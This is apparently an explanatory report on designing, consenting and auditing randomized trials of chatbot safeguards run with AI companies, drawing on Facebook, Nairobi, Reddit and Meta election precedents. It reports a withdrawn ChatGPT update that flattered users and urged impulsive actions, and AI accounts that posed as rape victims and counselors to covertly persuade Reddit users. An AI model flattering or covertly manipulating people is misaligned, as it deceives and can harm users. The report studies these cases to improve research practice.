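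Larger groups require a larger sample. If each region had 10,000 users, a correlation of 0.001 between users in the same region would multiply the required sample by 11. Each arm would then need about 3.3 million users in 327 regions, and few countries have that many regions available.

So the researchers have to weigh the likely bias from interference against the extra users needed to avoid it. People often keep health worries to themselves, so randomizing individual users is probably the better choice here. A smaller side study could treat different shares of staff in different workplaces to check whether that assumption is badly wrong. For a tool that teams use together, such as a shared coding agent, avoiding interference would be worth the extra users.

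The researchers can also concentrate on people the safeguard might affect. Suppose its detector would flag 4% of users at least once, and these users account for four-fifths of the cases. The company could run the detector in both groups but let it trigger the safeguard in only one. If the safeguard achieved its 10% overall reduction, the share of flagged users with the pattern would fall from 10% to 8.75%. Detecting that drop would take about 8,500 flagged users per arm. The company would still need about 213,000 users per arm to find that many, but the researchers could follow a much smaller group closely. They would have to count people from their first flag, because the safeguard may change whether later conversations get flagged.

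If even the best design is too small, J-PAL advises waiting. A null result from an underpowered study might lead a government to end a program that works. With AI, a company could also cite a small trial that found no harm as evidence that a risky feature is safe.

### Holdouts, staggered rollouts and encouragement

In the simplest design, half the users get the safeguard for twelve weeks and the other half get nothing. Companies often have other plans, but several of these still allow an experiment.

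If the company has already decided to launch the safeguard, it can still withhold it from a small random group, called a holdout. Equal groups require the fewest participants overall, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can enroll more. If 95% of participants get the safeguard, the experiment needs about 3.1 million people with it and 163,000 without it. An equal split would leave 297,000 without it. A holdout suits effects that build up slowly, since the company can keep it going for months without delaying the launch. It is a poor choice if the safeguard is likely to prevent serious injury.

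A staggered rollout eventually gives everyone the safeguard but randomizes the order in which they get it. *Real-World Challenges to Randomization and Their Solutions* (Heard, O'Toole et al., 2017) describes a US trial of home computers in which school officials thought it unfair to leave out any eligible student. The treatment group got computers at the start of the school year, and the control group got them at the end, just after the final survey.

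This design fits a company that wants to launch gradually anyway, perhaps to catch bugs. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought academics were missing a big opportunity in such launches. But the company has to randomize the order. If paying customers get the safeguard first, the comparison depends on the assumption that they resemble everyone else.

Staggered rollouts have predictable weaknesses. People who know something is coming may change their behavior beforehand, as parents might postpone buying a computer because the school has promised one. The comparison also ends when the last group gets the safeguard. If a health worry takes six months to fade, a twelve-week gap between groups will probably be too short to show the benefit.

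In an encouragement design, everyone can use the safeguard, but only a random group gets an invitation to turn it on. This design suits an optional setting that is already available, or a safeguard that the company can't ethically or legally withhold. Suppose 25% of invited users and 5% of the others turn it on, and the pattern is 0.01 percentage points rarer in the invited group. The invitation led an extra 20% of invited users to turn the safeguard on, so the safeguard reduced the pattern among those users by 0.01 / 0.20, or 0.05 percentage points.

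That calculation assumes the invitation works only by getting people to turn on the setting. But an email about compulsive health worries might itself make some people reconsider their habits. The experiment also needs far more users, because most people ignore an invitation. If only a fifth of the group turn on the setting because of the invitation, it needs about 25 times as many users, or more than 7 million per arm.

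### What to measure

Companies already track engagement, such as time spent, messages sent and thumbs-up ratings. These measures are easy to collect and cover everyone, but they are ambiguous here. If people with the safeguard send fewer messages, they may be worrying less, or they may have taken the same question to another chatbot.

The flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows that engagement metrics can be badly misleading. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated people's doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. A small trial before the launch had tracked usage patterns, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and which answers people preferred. Some expert testers thought the update felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the good numbers and launched it.

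This happened partly because OpenAI had also trained the update on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, whatever else it has learned. OpenAI concluded that its comparison "didn't have the right signals" and that it should have tested specifically for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The problem was the choice of measures rather than the random assignment, so a larger trial with the same measures would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

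Measures of a chatbot's replies can give useful evidence that the model changed as intended, but they don't show whether the people using it are better off. For example, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of replies that fell short of the company's standards in difficult mental health conversations by 65%.

To count users with the pattern, the company in the example needs a classifier, a program that reads conversations and decides whether someone keeps raising the same worry. Rare behavior is hard to measure this way, even with a good classifier. If the classifier catches 90% of users who have the pattern and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, fewer than a third of the flagged users actually have it, because almost all users don't. A 10% reduction in users with the pattern would then reduce flags by only 3%, and the experiment would need about 1.1 million users per arm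 instead of 297,000.

Worse, the safeguard may change the classifier's errors. The safeguard makes the chatbot talk about doctors instead of giving reassurance, so a classifier that reads whole conversations might rate them as healthier even if the user is just as frightened. The researchers could let the classifier read only the user's messages, although these may change in style too. Trained people should also label a random sample of conversations from both groups, including some that the classifier didn't flag, without knowing which group each came from. Users can help check the flags too. In the field study in *Safety Nudges* (2026), 45 chatbot users judged the relevance of automatic warnings about AI risks.

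Researchers can use a survey to ask about the harm directly. They also need fewer people if the survey produces a score instead of a yes or no. With about 1,570 completed questionnaires per arm, they could detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation in health anxiety, which is a small effect. If 30% of people reply, they would have to invite about 5,200 flagged users per arm. They should also survey people who have stopped using the chatbot, and ask respondents about other chatbots.

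*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* describes a trial that blocked AI assistants for some ChatGPT users and combined behavioral data and surveys in this way. A browser extension recorded whether participants complied, while surveys measured their loneliness and social life at the start, at the end and two weeks later. People who don't answer can bias any survey. If the safeguard annoys some users and they skip the survey, the remaining answers will make the safeguard look better than it is. Different response rates in the two groups would be a warning sign, but equal rates wouldn't rule out the problem.

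With participants' permission, the researchers could count visits to doctors using records from outside the company, which don't depend on participants filling in a form. But more visits could mean that people took the chatbot's advice, or that they now seek the same reassurance from a doctor every week. The researchers would need to decide beforehand which kinds of visit count as success.

The researchers should also check whether the safeguard itself causes harm. In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), users of AI companions complained of safety interventions that stigmatized them. A user in the example might feel dismissed, stop mentioning symptoms and miss a real illness. The researchers should ask participants in both groups whether they have put off medical care.

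### Fixing the plan in advance

An experiment that measures many outcomes will probably show an improvement in at least one of them by chance. If researchers examined 12 outcomes in each of four kinds of user, they would make 48 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a safeguard with no effect would have a 91% chance of producing at least one false positive if the comparisons were independent. A company that wanted good news could publish only that result.

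In pre-registration, researchers publish a dated copy of their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see any results. This makes it harder to change either one to fit the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends naming one primary outcome and reporting every later change to the plan. Researchers can still explore other outcomes, but they have to label the results as exploratory. Nobody has yet tested whether following the paper's 33 guidelines improves research.

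In the example, the researchers might name the share of users with the pattern after twelve weeks as the primary outcome in their plan, and health anxiety among flagged users as the main secondary outcome. They would also explain how to interpret a conflict between the two. If the pattern became rarer but anxiety stayed the same, people would most likely have taken their questions elsewhere, and the company shouldn't call the safeguard a success. A company may not want competitors to read about an unreleased feature, but some registries let researchers file a dated plan and keep it private for a while.

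Kelly and colleagues also want a stricter threshold for new claims about AI, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% instead of 5%. This would raise the example's requirement to about 503,000 users per arm. They allow a looser threshold for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group, so the usual 5% seems reasonable here. By their rule of thumb, detecting whether the safeguard works better for some people than others takes about four times as many users as detecting the main effect. The researchers should therefore pick the one or two comparisons that matter most, such as teenagers versus adults.

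### When the model changes during the trial

A chatbot may change during an experiment, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a clinical trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a public model, supposedly unchanged, had begun to refuse more requests while the researcher's team was still designing its study. The earlier version was no longer available. A change to the system prompt or a safety filter can have the same effect as a new model, and outsiders may never hear about it.

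Both groups need to get a new model at the same time, as with any other product change. A company could break this rule by accident if its engineers had built the safeguard for the old model and left the safeguard group on that model while the control group moved to the new one. Even a simultaneous update affects the result. If it made the chatbot less reassuring to everyone in week six, the safeguard would have less to correct from then on, and the researchers would be measuring its average effect across two systems.

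The interviewees mainly proposed that developers guarantee fixed versions, label every version clearly and give researchers secure access to old ones. An outside group depends on the developer choosing to do this, but an embedded group can write it into the agreement and have the company record the exact model, prompt and filters used in each conversation. The researchers can then estimate the effect separately before and after an update, though each estimate will be less precise.

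If the company freezes the chatbot for everyone in the trial, the comparison is cleaner, but by the end the result may describe a product that nobody else uses, even if the version is labelled. For most safeguards, it is probably better to let the model change for both groups on the same day and accept a messier estimate. Freezing makes more sense for a short trial of how a safeguard works.

### Uneven skill and leakage

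People also differ in how well they use AI. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might gain little from a model but succeed with it after six months of practice. In the example, skill makes the safeguard less effective, because an experienced user may realize that a new account, or a chat with the memory turned off, hides the earlier questions and brings the reassurance back.

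The interviewees suggested measuring skill before the trial, giving beginners some training and balancing skill across the groups. Researchers can balance skill through stratification, which means sorting people by experience and randomizing within each level. Stratification is most useful in small trials, because random assignment alone will make groups of 297,000 people very similar. Training suits a study of what a capable person could do with AI, but it would spoil a test of how ordinary users respond to a safeguard. None of these methods stops people from getting better at evading the safeguard after the trial ends.

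Paskov and colleagues distinguish spillover, in which the treatment's effects spread from person to person, from contamination, in which people in the control group get the treatment itself. Contamination is a serious problem in trials of whether AI helps people, because anyone told not to use AI can open a free chatbot. Interviewees' remedies included restricted laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty at the end of the trial that let participants admit to cheating without losing their pay or other benefits.

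In a trial run inside the product, people in the treated group can evade the safeguard, while people in the control group can't easily obtain it. Some interviewees would exclude from the data anyone who breaks the rules. This is risky because the people who evade a safeguard are probably the most anxious, and removing them from one group would make that group look healthier. Kelly and colleagues instead recommend analyzing everyone in their originally assigned group, which is known as an intention-to-treat analysis. The measured effect is smaller when many people evade the safeguard, but it is the effect the company would get if it launched the safeguard.

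A separate calculation can estimate the effect on people who complied, which helps distinguish a safeguard that doesn't work from one that works but is easy to avoid. An engineer might be able to make the second kind harder to avoid. Neither analysis can recover conversations that moved to a rival's chatbot.

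## Consent and protection of the people in the experiment

The trial of a safeguard against repeated health worries would enroll about 594,000 people, and most of them would never hear about it. Before it starts, the researchers and the company have to decide who reviews the plan, whether to ask users for permission, what they can withhold from the control group, when to stop the trial, and what to tell people afterward.

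### Who reviews the plan

Universities require an ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board (IRB), to approve research on people. The board weighs the risks to participants against the likely benefits and checks how the researchers will get consent. An American company that tests its own product with its own money usually needs no such approval. When a university and a company work together, each can conclude that the experiment needs no review.

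This happened with Facebook's experiment on emotional contagion, the spread of moods from person to person. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some positive posts from one group of users, some negative posts from another, and random posts from control groups. The experiment covered 689,003 people. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words.

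When Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014, critics objected that Facebook had tried to make people sadder without asking them. The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, but *Forbes* reported that the policy hadn't mentioned research until four months after the experiment. Kramer, who worked at Facebook, replied that the company had wanted to test a common worry that friends' cheerful posts make people feel left out. He apologized for the anxiety the paper had caused.

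Cornell University, where Jeffrey Hancock worked, decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock had seen only the results. But according to the paper, Hancock and Jamie Guillory had helped design the experiment. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of a way to opt out, while noting that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the usual rules.

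A joint experiment on a chatbot therefore needs one committee to review all of it, including the change the company makes. The committee should also have to approve any later change to the design.

### Whether responsibility passes to the partner

Cornell's reasoning resembles the "spheres of ethics" argument in Humphreys's *Reflections on the Ethics of Social Experimentation* (2015). Suppose community groups want to know whether street lights reduce violent crime in slums. The lights are meant to change the behavior of criminals, who would never consent and who lose out if the lights work. If the groups would have put up the lights anyway, and doing so is acceptable by the standards of their own work, perhaps they are responsible for the lights and the researcher only for the measurements.

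Humphreys doesn't dismiss this argument as a way to avoid responsibility. A local group may have a better right than a foreign academic to decide about street lights, and residents may find the group easier to hold to account. But the argument fails if the partner isn't really acting independently. The researcher also needs a reason to think the partner's standards are good enough. Otherwise, any group could excuse anything by calling it ethical in its own sphere.

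A study in Nairobi made the argument harder to defend. From 2014 the city's water company connected housing compounds in poor settlements to piped water, with a subsidy and a loan to each owner. Many owners didn't pay. Their contracts allowed the company to cut off the water, but it did so haphazardly. *Financing Municipal Water and Sanitation Services in Nairobi's Informal Settlements* (Coville, Galiani and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of enforcing the contracts systematically. In late 2018 the researchers randomly assigned 327 compounds with large debts to get a disconnection notice. The company delivered 299 notices and cut off 96 compounds, most of which had tenants. Some went without service for up to nine months, according to Devex's *A new research experiment in Kenya raises questions about ethics*.

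Among owners who lived elsewhere, the notices raised the share who paid something within a month from about 12% to 36%. Critics objected that the researchers had helped deprive poor people of water to collect debts. The owners had signed contracts, but their tenants, most of whom paid for water in their rent, had not. The service was also getting worse. "You pay for air," said a resident quoted in Africa Is a Country's *When economists shut off your water* (2023). In one settlement, the share of compounds that had received any water in the previous week fell from 95% in 2014 to 40% in 2018.

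Coville and colleagues replied that the company needed the money to keep the water flowing, that owners got several warnings and could plead hardship, and that kiosks nearby sold water. They found no sign of harm to tenants nine months later, but this is weak reassurance. Fewer than a third of the compounds assigned a notice lost their water, so the average over all of them understates any harm to those that did, and most of the disconnected compounds had been reconnected by the time of the survey. The results are also too imprecise to rule out an 11-point drop in the share of compounds with a working connection.

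The researchers' main defense was that the company would have disconnected people anyway. The same argument had persuaded the ethics board at Innovations for Poverty Action, whose staff helped with the fieldwork. The organization's *IRB Statement on Nairobi Water* (2020) explains that the board at first withheld approval and asked whether the study would make participants more likely to lose their water. The researchers replied that it wouldn't, and the board approved the study.

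As evidence for this, the paper reports that the company had cut off 8% of compounds in two settlements outside the study, compared with 2.9% of those in it. But the 2.9% includes compounds that the researchers had exempted from disconnection. Among compounds assigned a notice, the figure was 29%. These had large debts, so 8% isn't a fair comparison for them either. The figures suggest that the study didn't increase disconnections overall, but they can't show that families in compounds assigned a notice were no worse off. New Frame, a South African news site, doubted that the company had been planning large-scale disconnections. It also noted that the World Bank, which was helping to pay for the water program, employed two of the researchers. Nor was the company acting alone, since the research team had worked with it since 2012 and joined the workshops that chose the question.

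AI companies change their products constantly, so they can often say truthfully that they would have made a change anyway. It is more useful to ask what would have happened to each group without the researchers. If the company had planned to give everyone the health-worry safeguard in March, and the researchers persuade it to withhold the safeguard from half of its users until June, the researchers share responsibility for what happens to that half. The defense that the company would have made the change anyway also weakens as an embedded partnership matures, because researchers who help choose what a company studies can't claim that it acted independently of them.

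### Whether users must consent

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how the researchers randomly assigned posts to one of three kinds of AI reply. The first used only the post. The second was also tailored to the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their past posts. The third came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

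Nobody on the forum knew about the experiment while it was running, and the researchers told the moderators only afterward, even though the forum banned AI comments. The AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed an identity of this kind.

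The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university at first defended publication and called the risks minimal, though it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*.

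An ethics committee had reviewed the project, called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. But the advice wasn't legally binding. The moderators accused the researchers of adding the personalized arguments after the review, Notebookcheck reported.

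The experiment also provided less evidence than its headline result suggests. AI replies won deltas 9% to 18% of the time, compared with 3% for human comments, but that comparison wasn't randomized because every post in the experiment got an AI reply. The researchers also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts because those posts had been deleted. They randomized only the kind of AI reply each post got, and personalizing the replies made almost no difference (18% against 17%).

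Covert persuasion can be studied with volunteers. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally. This moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Participants knew that they were using a research platform, but not what the chatbot was trying to do. This is closer than a Reddit experiment to the situation people fear, in which AI companies quietly steer their users, but it can't show how people respond to a supposed stranger on Reddit.

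Full disclosure would have spoiled that study. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less when they know it is trying to persuade them. Humphreys describes several kinds of consent that reveal less in advance. The table adapts some of them to a chatbot.

| Kind of consent | How it could work | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Users read about the experiment and agree to join | Knowing the purpose may change what they do |
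| Blanket | Users choose in advance which types of experiment they would accept | They may not foresee the details |
| Proxy | Users appoint someone to see the full plan and decide for them | Slow and expensive to organize |
| Inferred | Researchers ask a sample of similar users whether they would mind being enrolled without notice | The people in the experiment never agree |
| After the fact | Researchers ask participants at the end whether they can use their data | The experiment has already happened to them |

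Blanket consent is probably the best default for a chatbot. The largest companies have so many users that they can't easily claim too few would agree. Volunteers may be less vulnerable than other users, so the results may not apply to all users, but random assignment among volunteers still gives a fair comparison. If the trial compares two wordings of a warning, inferred consent and an easy way to opt out may be enough. An experiment that tries to change people's moods or beliefs should require their individual consent, as OpenAI did in its study of loneliness.

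Users who agree to an experiment have not necessarily agreed to let strangers read their private conversations. People may object even to the use of their public posts. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper based on Reddit posts that its authors retracted after the community complained. Where possible, the company's software should count the outcomes and give researchers only the totals. The people who check the software's accuracy need to read some conversations, but they should read only those of users who have specifically agreed to this. Those users may write differently from everyone else, so the check will be less reliable, but protecting privacy justifies that loss.

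### What the control group may be denied

Doctors generally shouldn't give trial patients something worse than the standard treatment. MacKay, in *Enforcing Payment for Water Services*, suggests a similar minimum for experiments on public policy. MacKay prefers to set it at the best proven policy that the government can afford to sustain and that respects people's rights, because setting it at whatever people would have received without the study would permit very bad treatment in an unjust society. By this standard, it is unclear whether the Nairobi study was wrong, because the company may not have been able to afford free water for people who didn't pay.

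An AI company that has never protected its users from some harm could satisfy the weaker standard by continuing to do nothing. MacKay's standard would require it to give the control group any safeguard proven to work that it could afford to run. A trial can withhold a new safeguard only while there is real doubt about whether it does more good than harm.

The size of the possible loss matters too. If the health-worry safeguard works as well as the company hopes, withholding it from 297,000 people for twelve weeks would leave about 150 more of them with the harmful pattern. That may be acceptable when the safeguard could also discourage people from reporting real symptoms, but it wouldn't be if the harm were a suicide attempt. In that case, the researchers could compare two promising versions of the safeguard and keep the existing crisis messages on for everyone.

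People often dislike experiments even when neither group gets anything objectionable. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies of 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to prevent infections by printing safety rules on doctors' badges or displaying them on posters. Participants tended to accept either policy for everyone but were more likely to object if the director randomly tried both to see which saved more lives. The size of this aversion is disputed. *Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2020) found that people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worse of its two policies.

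Meyer and colleagues' finding is a good reason not to treat public discomfort as proof that an experiment is wrong. A company that gives everyone an untested feature exposes more people to its unknown effects than one that tries it on half of them. But the finding applies only when both options are acceptable. It can't justify posing as rape victims on Reddit, or withholding a safeguard that the company has good reason to think prevents serious injury. It also doesn't make consent unnecessary, since people who would accept either policy may still want a say in whether researchers study them.

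### Teenagers and research that follows a launch

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched a version of its chatbot for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI places users in this version automatically if they give an age in that range or software estimates that they are under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The teen version has stricter limits on content about self-harm and eating disorders, reminds teenagers to take breaks, and isn't supposed to encourage emotional dependence. Three weeks later, OpenAI offered $5 million for outside research on how AI affects this age group, including whether such safeguards work (*Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development*, 2026).

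OpenAI's decision to launch first was defensible, because making teenagers wait years for basic protections would be hard to justify. But it makes the effect of the launch difficult to measure. Comparing teenagers before and after August won't work well, since the American school year begins around then and changes their moods and their use of a chatbot. Comparing them with adults is little better. A staggered rollout in random order over even a few weeks would have let researchers measure early effects on things like late-night use, though not on emotional development.

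Researchers could still vary parts of the product without removing any protection, for example by testing whether a break reminder works better after 30 minutes or 60. OpenAI welcomes experiments in its call but doesn't offer to share ChatGPT data with applicants or change ChatGPT for them. The schedule is also tight, since OpenAI planned to choose projects by November 13 and wants an update in the first quarter of 2027. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) pointed out that this leaves about four months, part of which will go to ethical review.

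OpenAI requires applicants to explain how they will obtain the teenager's agreement and, where appropriate, a parent's consent. Asking parents can exclude the teenagers who most need studying, such as a girl who tells a chatbot about violence at home. Ethics committees can sometimes waive parental permission if they substitute another protection, such as an independent adult who looks after the teenager's interests. OpenAI also requires a plan for responding when a participant reveals harm or immediate danger. Every trial involving private conversations should have such a plan, whatever the participants' ages.

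### When to stop

The two sides also need someone to apply the stopping rules in the contract. In medical trials, an independent committee often reviews interim results that the researchers don't see. A committee for an AI trial could include a clinician, a statistician and a user representative, but nobody who would gain from the product's success. It should need less evidence to stop the trial for harm than for benefit, because pausing a good feature for a month usually does less damage than continuing a dangerous one.

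Statistics alone won't reveal the worst harms in time. Suppose the health-worry safeguard accidentally doubles the rate at which people delay treatment and die, from 1 to 2 in 100,000. About three people in the control group and six in the safeguard group would die this way during the trial. Even if the safeguard had no effect, chance alone would put six or more of nine deaths in its group about a quarter of the time.

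The committee should also investigate serious cases one by one. If a user died after the chatbot refused to discuss chest pain, the committee could pause the trial without waiting for a second death. But the company's logs may show only that the user stopped writing, so the researchers should give participants' families and doctors a way to report serious events. They should also compare early warning signs, such as people saying they have canceled an appointment.

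### What to tell people afterward

The Facebook users learned about the experiment more than two years later, from a scientific paper and the news. On Reddit, the researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, and the moderators told the forum on April 26.

Laboratory studies usually protect participants better. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a chatbot tried to persuade people of conspiracy theories after they had been warned that they might see inaccurate information. Everyone who heard those arguments then had to complete a session correcting them. A trial inside a chatbot could similarly send both groups a message describing the change, its purpose and the result. If the chatbot gave anyone false information, that should be corrected immediately rather than after the researchers finish their analysis.

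The message needs careful wording because telling a man that software flagged him for obsessive worry about brain tumors might worry him further. The company could send everyone the same general explanation and provide personal details only on request. It should also let people remove their data, and the researchers should report how many in each group did so.

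## Checking that the partner ran the experiment as agreed

Outside researchers usually see an experiment through data their partner collected. If a bug kept the health-worry safeguard from appearing on half the phones that should have shown it, the company could still, without anyone lying, send a file with a "yes" beside every user in the safeguard group.

Facebook made a mistake of this kind with data it gave to Social Science One, a project that arranges access for academics. The data should have covered how all US users interacted with links, but the New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that they covered only about half of those users, the ones whose political leanings Facebook could detect. Academics had been publishing studies based on the data for two years. According to Engadget, an outside researcher found the gap with the help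 of a transparency report that Facebook had released separately. One team then reran its analysis in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* and found that the error had exaggerated fake news's share of clicks. The error made Facebook look worse, so self-interest is unlikely to explain it.

Researchers can check who was in each group, whether the change reached them, what else the company changed, whether the groups differ where they shouldn't, and whether the raw data reproduce the result. These checks work best in this order, because a fault in the group assignment makes the later ones hard to interpret.

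### Assignment records and an uneven split

Suppose the data from the safeguard trial contain a million users, whom the company's software should have split evenly. There are 501,800 in the control group and 498,200 in the safeguard group. A split of 50.18% to 49.82% looks harmless, but a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with the expected ones, suggests otherwise:

χ² = (501,800 − 500,000)² / 500,000 + (498,200 − 500,000)² / 500,000 = 6.48 + 6.48 = 12.96

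The p-value is about 0.0003, so a fair split would produce a gap at least this large only about three times in 10,000. Engineers call such a gap a sample ratio mismatch, and it probably means that assignment or logging failed.

A gap of 3,600 people can ruin the result if the missing people differ from the rest. Suppose the safeguard helps no one but makes the app crash during very long conversations, before the software has logged the user. If 7% of the 3,600 missing people had the harmful pattern, about 250 cases would disappear from the safeguard group. The pattern would then seem to affect 0.45% of that group and 0.50% of the control group, which is almost exactly the improvement the company hoped for.

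Crashes, slow loading and filters that remove suspected bots are common causes of an uneven split. If a filter flags anyone who asks the same question 30 times, and the safeguard discourages people from doing that, the filter will remove more people from the control group. The company may also have counted only users who opened a certain screen, moved some customers between groups by hand, or started with 1% of users in the safeguard group and raised the share later without telling the researchers.

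Because the researchers supplied the random string, they can recalculate every user's group. If the recalculated groups are even but 3,600 safeguard users have no outcome data, the assignment worked and the logging failed. If some users' recorded groups differ from their recalculated ones, the assignment failed. The researchers can then look for a phone model, country or date where the problem is concentrated. They shouldn't delete 3,600 random users from the control group to make the groups equal, because the missing users weren't a random sample.

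An even split between groups doesn't rule out faults in the experiment, because two faults can cancel out and a small trial can't detect a small fault. With 23,000 participants, chance could easily produce a split of 50.18% to 49.82%.

### Delivery, other changes and placebo comparisons

Next, the researchers check whether people received the treatment recorded for them. Since the detector runs in both groups, they can calculate the share of flagged conversations that contain the safeguard's message, for each day and each version of the app. This share should be close to 100% in the safeguard group and zero in the control group.

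Poor delivery can make an effective safeguard look ineffective. If the message reached only 60% of the people it should have, a true reduction of 10% would be measured as 6%, and the trial's chance of detecting it would fall from 80% to about 39%. Proof of delivery is therefore even more important for a null result than for a positive one.

Some of that proof should come from outside the company's logs. Researchers can open ordinary-looking test accounts, which the software assigns to a group like any others, and ask about a headache every day. They can also ask volunteers in both groups to share what appears on their screens. These checks work like the unannounced visits that revealed that nurses were absent in Rajasthan.

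The company's notices of other product changes belong in a dated log, which the researchers can compare with any odd weeks in the data.

In a placebo comparison, researchers look for a difference where the treatment can't have caused one. They can compare the groups' behavior in the month before the trial, or something the safeguard couldn't affect, such as how long ago people opened their accounts. They can also ask the company to give both groups the same product for a week first. A large difference would mean the groups or the measurements weren't comparable. As with outcomes, the researchers should decide beforehand which comparisons matter.

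Finally, someone outside the company should recompute the main result from the original records instead of a summary table. This can reveal errors in the company's code, such as one that drops everyone who deleted the app, but it can't reveal events that the software never recorded.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election study

The closest precedent on a technology platform is a set of studies of the 2020 US election that academics conducted with researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. An independent observer watched the project from the choice of questions to the publication of data.

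Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, two professors with roles in Social Science One, chose 15 more academics, and Meta had no veto over their choice. From March 2020 the academics proposed studies of how the platforms affected the election, while Meta's researchers advised on what was feasible. Together they chose four subjects: false information and knowledge, polarization, political participation, and trust in democratic institutions.

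The supplement to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, describes the terms of the partnership with Meta. Meta paid for recruitment, data collection and participants' fees, but the academics took no money from it. They registered their plans in advance, and selected academics had the final say over each paper. Meta reviewed the designs for legal, privacy and feasibility problems. Before publication, it could request changes only to protect confidential or personal information, and it requested none to the advertising paper.

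Access to the data was much more limited. Meta's staff wrote most of the code that turned raw records into tables, and they usually ran the initial analyses. The academics reviewed the code, looked at samples and totals on a shared screen and, where possible, repeated the analysis on anonymized data inside Meta's own system. Meta measured what participants saw. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys that measured most of what participants thought, and it also matched participants to voting records.

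Meta showed 14.6 million Facebook users an invitation to take part in the research, and 193,880 of them (1.3%) agreed (Iyer 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). The table lists the main experiments.

| Change | Participants | Length | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of Meta's usual ranking | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | Three months | Less time on both platforms and more untrustworthy content, but no significant change in polarization |
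| No reshared posts | Drawn from the 193,880 Facebook volunteers | Three months | Less political news and some loss of news knowledge, but no significant change in polarization |
| Fewer posts from politically like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Three months | Such posts fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what people saw, with no measurable change in eight sets of attitudes |
| Account deactivated | 19,857 on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram | Six weeks | Less political participation, mainly online |
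| No political ads | 36,906 on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram | Six weeks | No detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout or votes |
| Fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread falsehoods | Nearly 16,000 across both platforms | Three months | Exposure fell by about 70%, with no measurable change in attitudes or beliefs |

The team planned 17 papers. Four came out in July 2023, and at least five more have followed, including Appel, Kim and colleagues' *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (2026) and Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues' *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026). The last of these appeared almost six years after the election. The researchers put anonymized data in a university archive, where others can apply to use it.

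The study passed several of the checks above. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reported that the two groups' demographics differed no more than chance would predict. They also published a daily graph of what each group saw. On November 2 and 3, the day before the election and election day, a technical fault partly restored like-minded posts to people who should have seen fewer of them. The graph shows this, but an average over all 91 days would have hidden it. The fault probably made little difference to a three-month treatment, but readers can judge that only because the researchers disclosed it.

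Other errors were harder to repair. In the advertising study, someone attached the wrong information about ads to the Instagram participants. By the time the team noticed, it had destroyed the link between the research data and people's accounts to protect their privacy, so it could recover the right information for only 13% of these participants. The error didn't affect the estimates of the effect of removing ads, because those didn't use the faulty data.

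The paper on like-minded sources also needed a correction (2023). One variable was supposed to count posts that had broken Facebook's policy on "coordinated inauthentic behavior," but Facebook doesn't apply that policy to individual posts. An outsider could have rerun the code correctly without learning that the label was wrong.

### "Independence by permission"

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer. He watched more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He concluded that the studies were rigorous, ethical and trustworthy, but that the project shouldn't be a model for future work with industry. He wrote that the academics were independent, but that this was "independence by permission" from Meta.

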